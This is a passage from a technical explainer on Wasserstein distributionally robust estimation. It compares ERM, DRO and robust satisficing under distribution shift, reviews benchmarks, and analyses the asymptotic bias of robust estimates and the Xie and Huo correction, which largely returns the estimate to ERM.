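According to Li and colleagues, Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick avoided the problem in 2023 by proving bounds that do not depend on dimension and allow the radius to stay large and cover shifts. They used the dual formula, which has a single multiplier λ and an ordinary average of φ_λ over the data. The worst-case loss around P_n is close to the worst-case loss around P* as long as the average of φ_λ under P_n is close to its average under P* for every θ and λ. Li and colleagues use the same idea in their own proofs. If the data, the loss and the slope of the loss are all bounded, the two worst-case losses differ by an amount of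 order n^(−1/2), even though P_n may be far from P* in Wasserstein distance.

This makes a worst-case guarantee practical at a fixed radius. Lee and Raginsky, and later An and Gao, bounded the gap between the robust estimate's worst-case loss and the lowest worst-case loss that any θ could achieve. For a particular Q inside the ball, however, a worst-case guarantee gives only an upper bound on the loss. In the running example, the bound of 1.87 holds under the measurement-error shift, but we can't tell from it that ERM would do better there.

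### Bounds for a particular target

Li and colleagues set out to prove a target guarantee. They bound the excess loss on Q, the amount by which the estimate's expected loss under Q exceeds the lowest possible. They assume that the data lie in a bounded region, that the loss is bounded, and that its slope in the data is at most L for every θ.

Besides ERM and DRO, they study robust satisficing, which Long, Sim and Zhou introduced. Instead of a radius, the developer chooses a tolerance ε, the amount of training loss to give up. With τ equal to the lowest training loss plus ε, the method finds the θ with the smallest k such that

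E_Q[ℓ(θ, ξ)] ≤ τ + k W₁(P_n, Q) for every Q

The method's fragility, k, is the maximum rate at which the loss may rise above τ as the distribution moves away from the sample. This limit applies to shifts of any size, because the method doesn't restrict the distribution to a ball around the sample.

Write D for the order-1 Wasserstein distance between P* and Q, and θ* for the parameter that is optimal on P*. Each bound includes these two costs:

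| Method | Cost of the shift | Cost of robustness |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | L × D | None |
| DRO | L × (D − ρ), or zero if ρ is at least D | Λ, the rise in θ*'s loss from P* to the worst distribution within ρ of it |
| Robust satisficing | k × D | ε |

Each bound also includes an environment gap and an allowance for sampling error. The gap is the lowest possible loss on P* minus the lowest possible loss on Q, and it is the same for all three methods.

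The ERM bound follows from the slope of the loss. Going from P* to Q can raise the expected loss by at most L × D, and ERM's loss on P* is close to the lowest possible.

The argument for DRO uses the distribution in the ball around P* that is nearest to Q, at distance D − ρ from Q. The robust estimate's loss on Q exceeds its loss on that distribution by at most L × (D − ρ). Its loss on that distribution can't exceed its worst-case loss over the ball. This worst-case loss is no higher than that of θ*, apart from sampling error, because DRO minimises the worst case. The worst-case loss of θ* is its loss on P* plus Λ.

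When ρ is no larger than D, DRO therefore reduces the shift term in the bound by Lρ but adds Λ for robustness. Λ can be as large as Lρ, which cancels the reduction, so the DRO bound is lower only if the loss of θ* is less sensitive to the data than the limit L.

Even then, a lower bound doesn't mean a lower loss, because θ* satisfies the DRO bound too. The loss of θ* at the nearest distribution in the ball is at most its loss on P* plus Λ, and moving from there to Q adds at most L × (D − ρ). If θ* is unique, ERM converges to it in large samples. The DRO bound therefore can't show that robust training beats ERM on the target. It is lower because it uses the actual sensitivity of θ* for the part of the shift inside the ball, while the ERM bound uses the highest sensitivity of any θ for the whole distance.

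The allowance for sampling error also favours ERM, because DRO's is larger by at least 72 × L × diameter/√n, where the diameter is the greatest distance between two possible data points. DRO's allowance for the shift is smaller by at most Lρ, so if the radius ρ is a tenth of the diameter, its full bound can't fall below ERM's until n exceeds 518,400. Constants in proofs like this are often loose, and the actual estimates may behave much better than the bounds suggest, but at ordinary sample sizes the theorem gives no numerical reason to prefer DRO.

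An example from the same paper shows the gap between the bounds and the estimates. Every training point is at z = 1, the loss is |1 − θz|, and θ must lie between 0 and 1. ERM gives θ = 1, with zero training loss. The worst-case loss in an order-1 ball of radius ρ is 1 − θ + ρθ. If ρ is below 1, this loss falls as θ rises, so DRO also gives θ = 1. If ρ is above 1, DRO jumps to θ = 0, which ignores the data. Robust satisficing gives θ = 1 − ε, so it moves away from ERM gradually as ε grows. The table gives the losses when every point at deployment is at a new location.

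| Location in use | Loss of ERM, and of DRO with ρ below 1 | Loss of robust satisficing with ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no shift) | 0 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 3 | 0.6 |
| −2 | 3 | 1.8 |

For a shift of size 3 and a radius of 0.5, the DRO bound is 3, the same as ERM's loss, with 2.5 for the shift and 0.5 for robustness. Robust satisficing has a lower bound of 1.8 because k is the fragility of the chosen θ. The tradeoff is a loss of 0.6 when there is no shift.

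The example doesn't establish that satisficing is the better method in general. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 proof by Wang, Ran and colleagues that, for convex losses, a developer can choose ρ and τ so that both methods return the same estimate. ρ and τ differ in how they translate knowledge about the shift into an estimate.

### Setting the radius from partial knowledge

A developer cannot tell from one source's training data how far the next source will be from it. Li and colleagues therefore compare the methods when the developer knows either the size of the shift or its direction. If the size is known, the developer sets DRO's ρ equal to it and satisficing's τ to the worst loss ERM could have at that distance. The robustness terms in the two methods' bounds are then about equal in large samples. DRO has the better bound because its shift term is zero, while satisficing's is k × D.

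If the developer knows only the direction of the shift, they have to guess its size. Satisficing has the better bound when the guess is low enough. When the guess is high enough for the ball to cover the target, DRO loses less from the shift but may give up more for robustness, because it prepares for every direction. But if the shift follows the worst-case direction, as an adversary who knows the model might arrange, DRO has the better bound unless the guess is much too low.

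These rules were tested on a newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders two products, at most 105 units in total, before knowing demand. Demand for each product is normally distributed with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 2, and the two demands have a correlation of 0.3. Each unsold unit costs 1. Each unit of unmet demand costs 3 for product 1 and 5 for product 2.

With an unrestricted order-1 ball, DRO would again choose the same order quantity as ERM. The steepest rate at which the loss rises with demand is the same for every order quantity, so the penalty is constant. The simulation instead lets the adversary move only the mean of the normal distribution, so it tests a narrower method than the one in the theorem.

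In the first experiment, the newsvendor knew the size of the shift but not its direction, and the researchers drew 500 directions at random. Overall, satisficing had higher losses than both DRO and ERM, and its gap with ERM grew with the size of the shift. DRO did much better than ERM in some directions and worse in others.

To see where the variation comes from, suppose the newsvendor faces the same costs, knows the original mean exactly and sets ρ = 16. ERM orders 51.3 units of product 1 and 51.9 of product 2. DRO orders 47.9 and 57.1, because running out of product 2 is the more expensive mistake.

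| Mean demand in use (product 1, product 2) | Expected loss of ERM | Expected loss of DRO |
|---|---|---|
| 50, 50 (no shift) | 5.5 | 14.1 |
| 66, 50 | 47.0 | 61.5 |
| 50, 66 | 72.9 | 51.4 |

DRO saves 21.5 if the extra demand is for product 2, loses 14.5 if it is for product 1, and loses 8.5 if demand stays the same. It does well on average over random directions if its gains on the expensive product outweigh its losses elsewhere. This ball is a poor choice for a developer who thinks demand for product 1 is more likely to rise.

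The second experiment fixed the size of the true shift at 16 and told the newsvendor its direction. The newsvendor's guess at the size ranged from a third of the true value to four times it, and the experiment used 50 directions for each product. When demand rose mainly for product 2, both robust methods could beat ERM at low guesses, and satisficing sometimes did better than DRO. DRO did better than satisficing when the guess was too high, but its losses also rose as the guess grew. When demand rose mainly for product 1, DRO stayed close to ERM at low guesses and did worse at high ones, while satisficing deteriorated quickly.

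Overestimating the shift also hurt performance in a larger simulation, where ten stores shared stock. The true shift was 4 and emergency orders cost 30 a unit. Both robust methods generally beat ERM when they assumed a smaller shift. But when the assumed shift was larger than 4 and advance orders cost only 5, DRO stocked far too much and did substantially worse than ERM. So assuming a large shift isn't a safe default, even though it gives a stronger worst-case guarantee.

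Sometimes a developer can use knowledge of the direction of a shift to narrow the ball. *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts* (Bouyamourn, 2026) applies this idea to choosing where to run social experiments. Researchers often know how their sites differ from the places where a policy will operate; for example, participating schools may be richer. The method chooses sites to limit the worst error under shifts in that direction.

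Bouyamourn tested it by reanalysing the Tennessee STAR education experiment and a study of microcredit in rural Morocco. The method had the lowest average bias and mean squared error of those compared. The simulated shifts followed the direction specified in the method, so these results show how much it helps to specify the direction correctly, but not how much harm a wrong direction would do.

### Benchmarks on real shifts

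Real shifts may not resemble the ones in a developer's ball. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) compared 22 methods, including robust methods, ordinary neural networks and ensembles of decision trees, on seven shifts in United States census data and traffic records. They trained more than 86,000 configurations. The robust methods' accuracy varied considerably with their settings, and the ranking of methods changed from one shift to another.

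The expanded study, published in *Management Science* in 2026 with Wang as first author, covers 45 methods and 172 pairs of training and target distributions. In it, robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The choice of underlying model and the tuning affected performance more than the shape or radius of the ambiguity set did.

The type of shift may explain part of this. In the 2023 study, 169 pairs lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy. In 87 per cent of those pairs, a change in the relation between inputs and labels accounted for over half of the loss, and a change in the mix of inputs accounted for the rest. For example, a model that predicts income was 81.7 per cent accurate in California but 71.4 per cent in Puerto Rico. Adding a feature for how well people speak English cut the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1.

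No radius could have supplied that feature. A robust estimator can make a model rely less on its existing inputs, but it can't add information that those inputs lack. *When Shift Happens* (2026) supports this explanation. It argues that ERM can match or beat specialised methods because of hidden confounding, in which unobserved factors affect both inputs and labels. It also reports that models generalise better to new distributions when they use all the available features, including ones that don't cause the outcome.

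*Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) found similarly small differences. The table gives accuracy on the paper's sepsis and unemployment tests. The last two columns show accuracy after the shift.

| Method | Sepsis, no shift | Unemployment, no shift | Sepsis, shifted | Unemployment, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 98.8% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 96.0% |
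| DRO | 98.8% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 96.1% |
| DRO over groups defined by label | 98.8% | 94.7% | 92.5% | 92.6% |
| CatBoost, an ensemble of decision trees | 98.8% | 97.3% | 92.5% | 96.2% |

The sepsis results are weak evidence either way. Most methods have identical accuracy, probably because sepsis is uncommon and a model can be right about most patients by predicting that nobody has it. The unemployment results are more informative. Ordinary DRO was within 0.2 points of the alternatives, and the version that protects each label group was 3.4 points less accurate than an ordinary network after the shift.

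These benchmark results are consistent with the worst-case guarantees, because a method can lower its worst-case loss without improving accuracy on the particular targets tested, which nobody chose to defeat the model. The robust method in the 2023 study's main comparison also uses a chi-squared ball, so the study's results apply less directly to Wasserstein estimators. Still, the benchmark results are evidence against using DRO as a general remedy for natural shifts that the developer knows little about.

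Liu and colleagues found that even a small validation set from the target helped considerably. With a few hundred labelled examples from the new users, a developer could choose ρ by measuring performance directly. The developer could also use the examples to find out which feature is missing, or add them to the training data, and any robust method should have to outperform these uses of the examples.

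## Why is the robust estimate biased, and how is the bias removed?

The robust estimate is biased because it minimises the training loss plus a penalty on sensitivity to the inputs, and the parameter that best fits the source usually isn't the least sensitive one. When the radius is small, a formula gives the size and direction of this bias, so a statistician can estimate and subtract it. *Adjusted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimator in Statistical Learning* (Xie and Huo, 2024) proposes this correction and proves that it removes the bias in large samples. The correction also removes almost everything that distinguishes the robust estimate from ERM. In linear regression, one form of the corrected estimate is exactly ordinary least squares.

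### The limit theorem

With θ* again the best parameter on P*, let the radius shrink as ρ = τ/√n for some constant τ. The error of the robust estimate, θ_rob − θ*, then shrinks at the same rate, so statisticians multiply it by √n to keep it at a stable size. Blanchet, Murthy and Si proved that this scaled error approaches a normal distribution as n grows. In their version the adversary may move every part of a data point. Xie and Huo adapted the theorem to supervised learning by fixing the labels, and obtained

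√n(θ_rob − θ*) → N(−C⁻¹H, D)

The asymptotic bias is −C⁻¹H, the mean of this limiting distribution. Its two ingredients are

C = E_{P*}[∇²_θ ℓ]

H = τ ∇_θ √( E_{P*}‖∇_x ℓ‖² )

with both derivatives at θ = θ*. C is the curvature of the expected loss, which measures how quickly the loss rises as θ moves away from its best value. The square root in H is the sensitivity of the loss to its inputs, the same quantity as in the gradient penalty. H is therefore the rate at which sensitivity changes with θ, multiplied by τ. If a small change in θ would make the model much less sensitive at little cost in fit, H is large, C is small and the bias is large.

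The covariance D equals C⁻¹ Cov(∇_θ ℓ) C⁻¹, which is also the covariance of ERM. In the limit, robust training moves the centre of the distribution of estimates but doesn't narrow it.

In the running example, with a true coefficient of 1 and noise of standard deviation σ = 1, C is 2. The sensitivity is 2|θ|√MSE(θ), and its slope at θ = 1 is 2σ, because MSE is at its minimum there and has zero slope. So H = 2τσ, and the formula gives a bias of τσ/√n, or ρσ, towards zero. The exact bias is ρσ/√(1 − ρ²), which exceeds the formula's value by 0.5 per cent at ρ = 0.1 and by 15 per cent at ρ = 0.5. The formula is accurate for the small radii in the theorem and becomes unreliable as the radius grows.

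The bias and the standard error, which here is 1/√n, shrink at the same rate as the sample grows, so the bias is always τ standard errors, however much data the developer collects. This matters for anyone who wants to interpret the coefficient as well as predict with it. One way to set the radius is to use the smallest one at which the ball contains, 95 per cent of the time, some distribution whose best coefficient is the true one. For that radius, the formula in Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen gives τ ≈ 1.39 in the running example. The mean squared error of the robust estimate is then 1 + τ², or about 2.9, times that of ERM, and a standard 95 per cent confidence interval around the robust estimate would contain the true coefficient only about 72 per cent of the time.

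The theorem requires a loss that is convex in θ and twice differentiable, with bounded second derivatives in the inputs. The convexity requirement again excludes most neural networks. The theorem also requires that a single value of θ be best and that the number of parameters stay fixed as n grows. Linear and logistic regression meet these requirements under mild conditions on the features.

### Where the bias comes from

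The proof compares the two training objectives very close to θ*. Write θ = θ* + u/√n, so that u is the scaled error, and multiply the change in each objective by n. For ERM, a second-order expansion of the average loss gives approximately

G·u + ½ uᵀCu

where G is √n times the average gradient of the loss at θ*. The expected gradient at θ* is zero, so by the central limit theorem G is roughly normal with mean zero. It represents the accidents of the sample. This expression is smallest at u = −C⁻¹G, which is the familiar limit for ERM.

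The robust objective adds the gradient penalty, ρ times the sensitivity. Moving θ by u/√n changes the sensitivity by its slope times u/√n. Multiplying by n and by ρ = τ/√n cancels every power of n and leaves H·u. The next term in the expansion of the worst-case loss is of order ρ², and its contribution vanishes as n grows. The robust objective is therefore approximately

(G + H)·u + ½ uᵀCu

and its minimum is at u = −C⁻¹G − C⁻¹H. The penalty tilts the objective by a constant slope H, and the minimum moves by that slope divided by the curvature. Because the objective is convex, the minimiser of the actual objective approaches the minimiser of this approximation.

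G is the same in both expressions because both estimates use the same sample. This gives a stronger result than two separate limits would:

θ_rob = θ_ERM − C⁻¹H/√n + (terms smaller than 1/√n)

In large samples, the robust estimate is the ERM estimate plus a displacement with almost no randomness. In the simulated regressions on two correlated features, with a correlation of −0.95 and both true coefficients equal to 0.5, Blanchet, Murthy and Si found that the robust estimate fell inside the usual 95 per cent confidence region around the ERM estimate in 75.8 per cent of data sets. They note that this share goes to zero as n grows, because the displacement in this example is larger than the region and both shrink at the same rate.

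The same argument explains why the theorem uses a radius of order 1/√n. If the radius shrinks faster, the tilt disappears and the robust estimate has the same limit as ERM. If it shrinks more slowly, the bias outweighs the sampling error. With ρ = n^(−1/4) in the running example, 10,000 points give a bias of about 0.10 and a standard error of 0.01. Reducing the bias to 0.01 would take 100 million points. Protection against a lasting shift requires a fixed radius, which the theorem doesn't cover.

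### The direction of the bias

For a model whose predictions depend on x only through θ·x, the gradient of the loss with respect to x is θ times ℓ′, the derivative of the loss with respect to the prediction θ·x. The sensitivity is then ‖θ‖ √E[(ℓ′)²]. Its slope has one part from the change in ‖θ‖ and another from the change in √E[(ℓ′)²]. Xie and Huo show that the part from √E[(ℓ′)²] is zero at θ* for linear, logistic and Poisson regression, which leaves

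H = τ √( E_{P*}[(ℓ′)²] ) θ*/‖θ*‖

H points along θ*, so the penalty pushes the estimate towards the origin. But the bias is −C⁻¹H, which can point in a considerably different direction from −H when features are correlated.

Suppose two features have variance 1 and correlation 0.95, the noise has standard deviation 1, and the true coefficients are 1 and 0. At ρ = 0.01 with a very large sample, the robust coefficients are about 0.91 and 0.09, so some weight has moved from the feature that matters to one that has no effect. This barely affects predictions while the features stay correlated, and spreading the weight makes the model less sensitive to a change in either one. But a developer who reads the coefficients as a description of what annotators value would wrongly conclude that they value the second feature.

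### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

Xie and Huo begin with a general result about biased estimators. Suppose √n(θ̂ − θ*) approaches a normal distribution with mean b(θ*) and covariance D. If the function b were known, subtracting b(θ̂)/√n would centre the limit at zero. In practice b depends on the unknown P*, so the statistician has to replace it with an estimate b_n from the sample. They prove that

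θ̂ − b_n(θ̂)/√n

has a limit with mean zero and the same covariance D, provided that b_n is differentiable near θ*, its slope there stays bounded, and b_n(θ*) approaches b(θ*).

The proof has to show that b_n(θ̂) approaches b(θ*), even though both the function b_n and the parameter θ̂ are estimates. The difference between b_n(θ̂) and b_n(θ*) is at most the slope of b_n times the distance from θ̂ to θ*, which goes to zero because the slope is bounded and θ̂ approaches θ*. The remaining difference, between b_n(θ*) and b(θ*), goes to zero by assumption. The correction therefore subtracts the right amount, up to an error that is negligible relative to the sampling noise.

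Subtracting the bias is asymptotically optimal among smooth transformations of θ̂. The lowest asymptotic mean squared error any of them can achieve is the trace of D, the sum of the variances of the coefficients. If the transformed estimate is still to converge to θ*, the transformation must leave nearby parameters almost unchanged. It can therefore move the centre of the distribution by an amount of order 1/√n, but it can't reduce the spread. For the robust estimate, D is also the covariance of ERM, so the correction can at best match the large-sample accuracy of ordinary training.

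Applied to the robust estimate, where b = −C⁻¹H, the correction becomes an addition:

θ_adj = θ_rob + C_n⁻¹H_n/√n

C_n and H_n estimate the curvature and the scaled slope of the sensitivity by replacing expectations under P* with sample averages and θ* with θ_rob. The correction requires no further optimisation once the robust estimate is available. Xie and Huo prove that the adjusted estimate is asymptotically unbiased by checking the conditions of their general theorem. C_n and H_n converge to C and H by the law of large numbers, and extra smoothness of the loss keeps the slope of C_n⁻¹H_n bounded.

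For linear regression with noise of standard deviation σ, the published definition is

θ_adj = θ_rob + ρσ A⁻¹ θ_rob/‖θ_rob‖

where A is the sample average of xxᵀ. In the running example this adds back about ρσ, which is the bias from the formula. In practice σ is usually unknown, and a statistician would have to estimate it.

For logistic regression, let p be the probability of a positive label under θ_rob for a given input. The adjustment is

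θ_adj = θ_rob + ρ √( E_{P_n}[p(1 − p)] ) ( E_{P_n}[p(1 − p) xxᵀ] )⁻¹ θ_rob/‖θ_rob‖

The weight p(1 − p) is largest, at 1/4, when the predicted probability p is 1/2, and approaches zero as p approaches 0 or 1. It appears twice because it is both the curvature of the logistic loss and, if the model is correct, the expected value of (ℓ′)². When labels are easy to predict, p is usually near 0 or 1, so the curvature is small and the bias can be large.

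### The experiments

Xie and Huo tested the adjustment on simulated data with two independent standard normal features. In the logistic experiment, the true coefficients were 1/√17 and 4/√17 (about 0.24 and 0.97). In the linear experiment, they were 3/√10 and −1/√10 (about 0.95 and −0.32), with σ = 0.1. The sample sizes were 500, 700, 1,000, 1,500, 1,800 and 2,000, and τ was 1.5, 2, 2.5 or 3. For each combination, Xie and Huo generated five data sets, computed the robust estimate with an iterative algorithm of up to 50,000 steps and then applied the adjustment.

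The experiments measured error as the squared distance between the estimated and true coefficients. The adjusted estimate had a lower average error than the robust estimate at every sample size and every τ, in both the linear and logistic models. In individual data sets, the adjustment always reduced the error in the linear experiment and usually did in the logistic one. It also reduced the loss, but in the logistic experiment the plotted reductions were at most about 0.01, compared with a loss of about 0.6.

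The logistic results fit the theory reasonably well. With these features, the bias formula gives about 3.15τ/√n, which is 0.42 at n = 500 and τ = 3, for a coefficient vector of length 1. That predicts a mean squared error of about 0.20 for the robust estimate and 0.02 for the adjusted one, and the axis of the published plot runs to 0.175. The formula also predicts some failures, because at τ = 1.5 sampling noise should push ERM so far from the origin in nearly a fifth of data sets that shrinkage brings the estimate closer to the truth. In a separate check with 200 points, the scaled errors of the logistic robust estimate were already roughly normal with a nonzero mean.

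The linear results are harder to interpret. With σ = 0.1, the squared bias should be τ²σ²/n, or 0.00018 at n = 500 and τ = 3, but the plot's axis runs to 0.0175. The plots are also inconsistent with each other. With these features, reducing the squared error should reduce the squared loss by about the same amount, but at τ = 3 the axis runs to 0.020 for the reduction in squared error and only to 0.00175 for the reduction in loss. The noise level or the plotting scale may differ from the published description. The results agree with the theory in direction, but their size is poor evidence of how much the adjustment helps.

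The design also limits what the experiments can establish. They used only five data sets per setting, though a simulation this small could easily have used thousands. The paper doesn't specify whether the loss was measured on training data or new data. If it was training data, an estimate close to ERM was bound to have the lower loss, because ERM minimises that loss. More importantly, there was no shifted test data, so the robust estimate's protection could not help in any setting. The experiments also compared the adjusted estimate only with the robust one. A comparison with ERM would have been easy to add and would have shown how close the adjusted estimate is to ERM.

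### What the adjustment returns

In linear regression, this closeness follows from the condition that defines the robust estimate. With squared loss, θ_rob minimises √MSE(θ) + ρ‖θ‖ on the sample. If θ_rob isn't zero, the slope of this objective must be zero there. The slope of √MSE is −A(θ_OLS − θ_rob)/√MSE(θ_rob), where θ_OLS is the ordinary least-squares estimate, and the slope of the penalty is ρθ_rob/‖θ_rob‖. Setting their sum to zero and solving for θ_OLS gives

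θ_OLS = θ_rob + ρ √MSE(θ_rob) A⁻¹ θ_rob/‖θ_rob‖

The right-hand side has the same form as the adjusted estimate, except that √MSE(θ_rob), the root-mean-square residual at the robust estimate, replaces the σ in the published linear definition. Xie and Huo also give this version, as the sample form of their simplified H for models that depend on θ·x. With this version, the adjustment returns the ordinary least squares estimate exactly, in every sample and at every radius for which the robust estimate is nonzero.

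The other versions come close to ordinary least squares. With the true σ, the adjusted estimate differs from it only because the root mean square of the residuals at the robust estimate isn't exactly σ. The general formula, without the simplification, gives θ_OLS − ρ²A⁻¹θ_rob. The table shows the results of all three for the running example with an unlimited sample, where ERM gives 1.

| Radius ρ | Robust estimate | Adjusted, with residuals | Adjusted, with true σ | Adjusted, general formula |
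|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.899 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.991 |
| 0.3 | 0.686 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.938 |
| 0.5 | 0.423 | 1 | 0.923 | 0.894 |

These radii are larger than the theorem is meant for at this sample size, but the general formula still removes most of the bias. At ρ = 0.5, it removes 82 per cent of the distance between the robust estimate and ERM.

Newton's method explains why. It minimises a function by moving from the current point to the minimum of the quadratic function with the same slope and curvature there. At the robust estimate, the slopes of the training loss and the penalty cancel, so the slope of the training loss is −H_n/√n, up to terms of order 1/n. A Newton step on the training loss from θ_rob therefore leads to θ_rob + C_n⁻¹H_n/√n, which is the adjusted estimate. In effect, the adjustment drops the penalty and takes one step of ordinary training. Squared loss is quadratic,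 so one exact step reaches its minimum. Logistic loss is not quadratic, but the step starts within a distance of order 1/√n of the minimum and should end within order 1/n.

The limit theorem gives the same conclusion for any loss that satisfies its conditions. In large samples θ_rob equals θ_ERM − C⁻¹H/√n, and the adjustment adds C_n⁻¹H_n/√n. Since C_n⁻¹H_n approaches C⁻¹H, the two displacements cancel:

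θ_adj = θ_ERM + (terms smaller than 1/√n)

The sampling error of ERM is of order 1/√n, so the gap between the adjusted estimate and ERM tends to zero relative to the standard error as n grows. In the running example with τ = 2, the general formula gives a gap of about a third of a standard error at n = 100 and 4 per cent of one at n = 10,000. A developer who wants an unbiased estimate could therefore use ERM instead of robust optimisation and get practically the same answer with less computation.

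The adjustment is undefined if the robust estimate is exactly zero, because θ_rob/‖θ_rob‖ then divides by zero. Xie and Huo exclude this case, which becomes rare in large samples if the true parameter isn't zero but can be common in small ones. In the simulation with a correlation of −0.95 and true coefficients of 0.5, the features' effects largely cancel out, so the features explain little of the label. With the recommended radius of about 0.2, the robust estimate should be exactly zero in roughly five out of six data sets.

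Returning to ERM can also make an estimate less accurate, even without a distribution shift. Xie and Huo show that the adjusted estimate has a lower asymptotic mean squared error than the robust one, but this assumes that the two have the same covariance. Their covariances differ in small samples with correlated features, where the penalty stabilises the robust estimate by adding curvature in directions where the data provide very little.

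In the version of the simulation with a correlation of +0.95, the recommended radius at n = 100 is again about 0.2. The mean squared error is about 0.02 for the robust estimate and 0.2 for ERM, so removing the bias would increase the error roughly tenfold. But the limit theorem predicts that the robust estimate should be about 5 per cent worse. This prediction becomes accurate only when the curvature from the penalty is small compared with the curvature from the data. With τ held constant, it takes more than a million data points to bring the penalty's curvature down to a twentieth of the data's. Xie and Huo's experiments used independent features, for which the robust estimate's advantage over ERM is small.

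## When does the bias correction fail?

The bias correction fails when the developer chose robust training to prepare for a distribution shift, because it removes the bias that provides the protection. The formula also fails for large radii, for robust estimates of exactly zero, and for models with more parameters than the data can determine. The correction works when the question concerns P*, the distribution that generated the training data, because the bias then serves no purpose in large samples.

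### Questions about the training distribution

Suppose a researcher fits a regression to find out how much a group of annotators valued brevity. The answer doesn't depend on future users, so a coefficient that robust training has pulled towards zero is wrong. A standard 95 per cent interval around the robust estimate also contains the true coefficient less than 95 per cent of the time. Centring the interval on the adjusted estimate restores 95 per cent coverage in large samples, as would centring it on the ERM estimate.

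ERM is also hard to beat at prediction when the data distribution doesn't shift. *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization* (Lam, 2021) proves that no smooth method whose robustness vanishes as the sample grows can improve on ERM in large samples. The theorem covers procedures that have a tuning parameter λ and reduce to ERM at λ = 0. For the robust estimate, λ is the radius ρ.

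Lam compares methods by their excess loss on P*, which varies from sample to sample, so the theorem compares distributions of excess loss. For any function u that never decreases and never curves downwards, the expected value of u(excess loss) is, to leading order, no higher for ERM than for the other method. Such a function describes the preferences of someone who wants lower losses and dislikes uncertainty about them, so that person can't do better than ERM to leading order.

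The theorem requires a fixed number of parameters, a λ that tends to zero, and an expected loss that is smooth with zero slope at θ*. The estimate must also respond smoothly to the data and to λ, so that its error is

θ̂ − θ* = (average of n independent terms with mean zero) + λK + (smaller terms)

for some fixed vector K. For the robust estimate, K is the bias per unit of radius. The last condition is that KᵀCK isn't zero, where C is again the curvature of the expected loss. Lam checks these conditions for order-1 Wasserstein balls when the loss is convex in the data, and also for smooth divergence balls, penalties such as ridge regression, and some Bayesian methods.

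The proof starts from the fact that the expected loss is nearly quadratic close to θ*. If λ = a/√n, the excess loss multiplied by n is approximately

½YᵀCY + ½a²KᵀCK + aKᵀCY

where Y is normal with mean zero and represents the scaled error of ERM. The first term is ERM's own excess loss. The second is a fixed positive cost. The third has mean zero even for someone who knows ERM's excess loss, because Y and −Y are equally likely and give the same first term. Tuning λ at this rate therefore adds a cost and extra uncertainty. If λ shrinks faster than 1/√n, both additions disappear and the method ties with ERM. If λ shrinks more slowly, the fixed cost outgrows everything else.

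In the running example, the scaled excess loss (n times the excess loss) is Y² for ERM and (Y − τ)² for the robust estimate, where Y is standard normal. If τ = 1.39 and ERM misses by one standard error, ERM's scaled excess loss is 1, while the robust estimate's is 0.15 when Y = 1 and 5.7 when Y = −1. At this τ, the robust estimate is closer to the truth than ERM in about a quarter of samples, but its scaled excess loss has mean 2.9 and variance 9.7, compared with 1 and 2 for ERM.

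This is compatible with the well-known result that a little ridge regression always reduces expected squared error. Lam's explanation is that the reduction is only of order 1/n², while the excess loss is of order 1/n. With 100 points in the running example, shrinking the least-squares estimate by 1 per cent lowers the expected excess loss from 0.0100 to 0.0099. In a typical sample, the two methods' losses differ by about 0.002 in either direction, so an average gain of 0.0001 hardly matters.

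The theorem does not apply to the adjusted estimate, because bias correction makes K zero, which violates the last condition. With a radius of order 1/√n, the adjusted estimate matches ERM to leading order. If the radius shrinks more slowly, Lam notes that the comparison is inconclusive when KᵀCK is zero, and the remaining bias then has to be worked out case by case.

### What robust training is for, if not accuracy

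Blanchet and colleagues accept the objection if mean squared error in large samples is the only criterion. They reply that DRO can still help when the loss isn't smooth, when the sample is small relative to the information the problem requires, or when the aim is to hedge against a different risk.

The first two replies describe cases outside the theorem, and Lam lists similar exceptions. With a non-smooth loss, ERM's excess loss may shrink at the rate 1/√n instead of 1/n, and Duchi and Namkoong showed that a chi-squared ball can restore the faster rate in certain examples. For small samples, Lam cites operational statistics, a method for inventory problems that beats simple choices such as ERM at every sample size and every value of the unknown parameter. These are good reasons to use some alternative to ERM, but they don't favour a Wasserstein ball in particular and have little to do with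 distribution shift.

Hedging against distribution shift requires a radius that doesn't shrink to zero as the sample grows. Lam's theorem then no longer applies, but the robust estimate does worse than ERM on P* by an amount that more data doesn't remove. The developer has to accept this gap in exchange for protection against shift.

### Under a shift, the bias is the hedge

The table shows how the correction changes this trade-off in the running example, with an unlimited sample. The adjusted figures use the general formula, and the ERM columns give the figures for the version that uses the residuals.

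| Radius ρ | ERM, no shift | Robust, no shift | Adjusted, no shift | ERM, worst case | Robust, worst case | Adjusted, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.21 | 1.20 | 1.21 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.33 | 1.01 | 2.25 | 1.87 | 2.11 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 1.00 | 2.89 | 2.00 | 2.87 |

At ρ = 0.5, the correction removes nearly all of the loss that robust training adds when there is no shift, but it also removes almost two-thirds of the reduction in worst-case loss. At ρ = 0.7, it removes more than 97 per cent of that reduction.

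The approximation behind the limit theorem shows that, for small radii, robust training lowers the worst-case loss by ½HᵀC⁻¹H/n and raises the average loss without a shift by the same amount, to leading order. In the running example, both amounts are about ρ². Full correction reverses both changes. No refinement of the formula could remove the bias and keep the protection, because robust training lowers the worst-case loss by moving the parameter.

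Whether the correction is worthwhile therefore depends on how likely a harmful shift is. Suppose the inputs either stay the same or shift in the way that raises ERM's loss most. At ρ = 0.5, this shift raises ERM's loss to 2.25 and the robust estimate's to 1.80, a difference of 0.45. Without the shift, the robust estimate's loss is 0.33 higher than ERM's. The robust estimate has the lower average loss if the probability of the shift is above 43 per cent. At ρ = 0.1, the threshold is 46 per cent. A developer who thinks the shift is much less likely than that should prefer ERM, unless avoiding the worst outcome matters more than the average.

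The correction can also help under a mild shift. Under the earlier measurement-error shift, the adjusted estimate at ρ = 0.5 has a loss of 1.21, below ERM's 1.25 and the robust estimate's 1.38. The best coefficient for this shift is 0.8. The robust coefficient of 0.42 is much too small, while the adjusted coefficient of 0.89 happens to be close to the best value.

### Removing part of the bias

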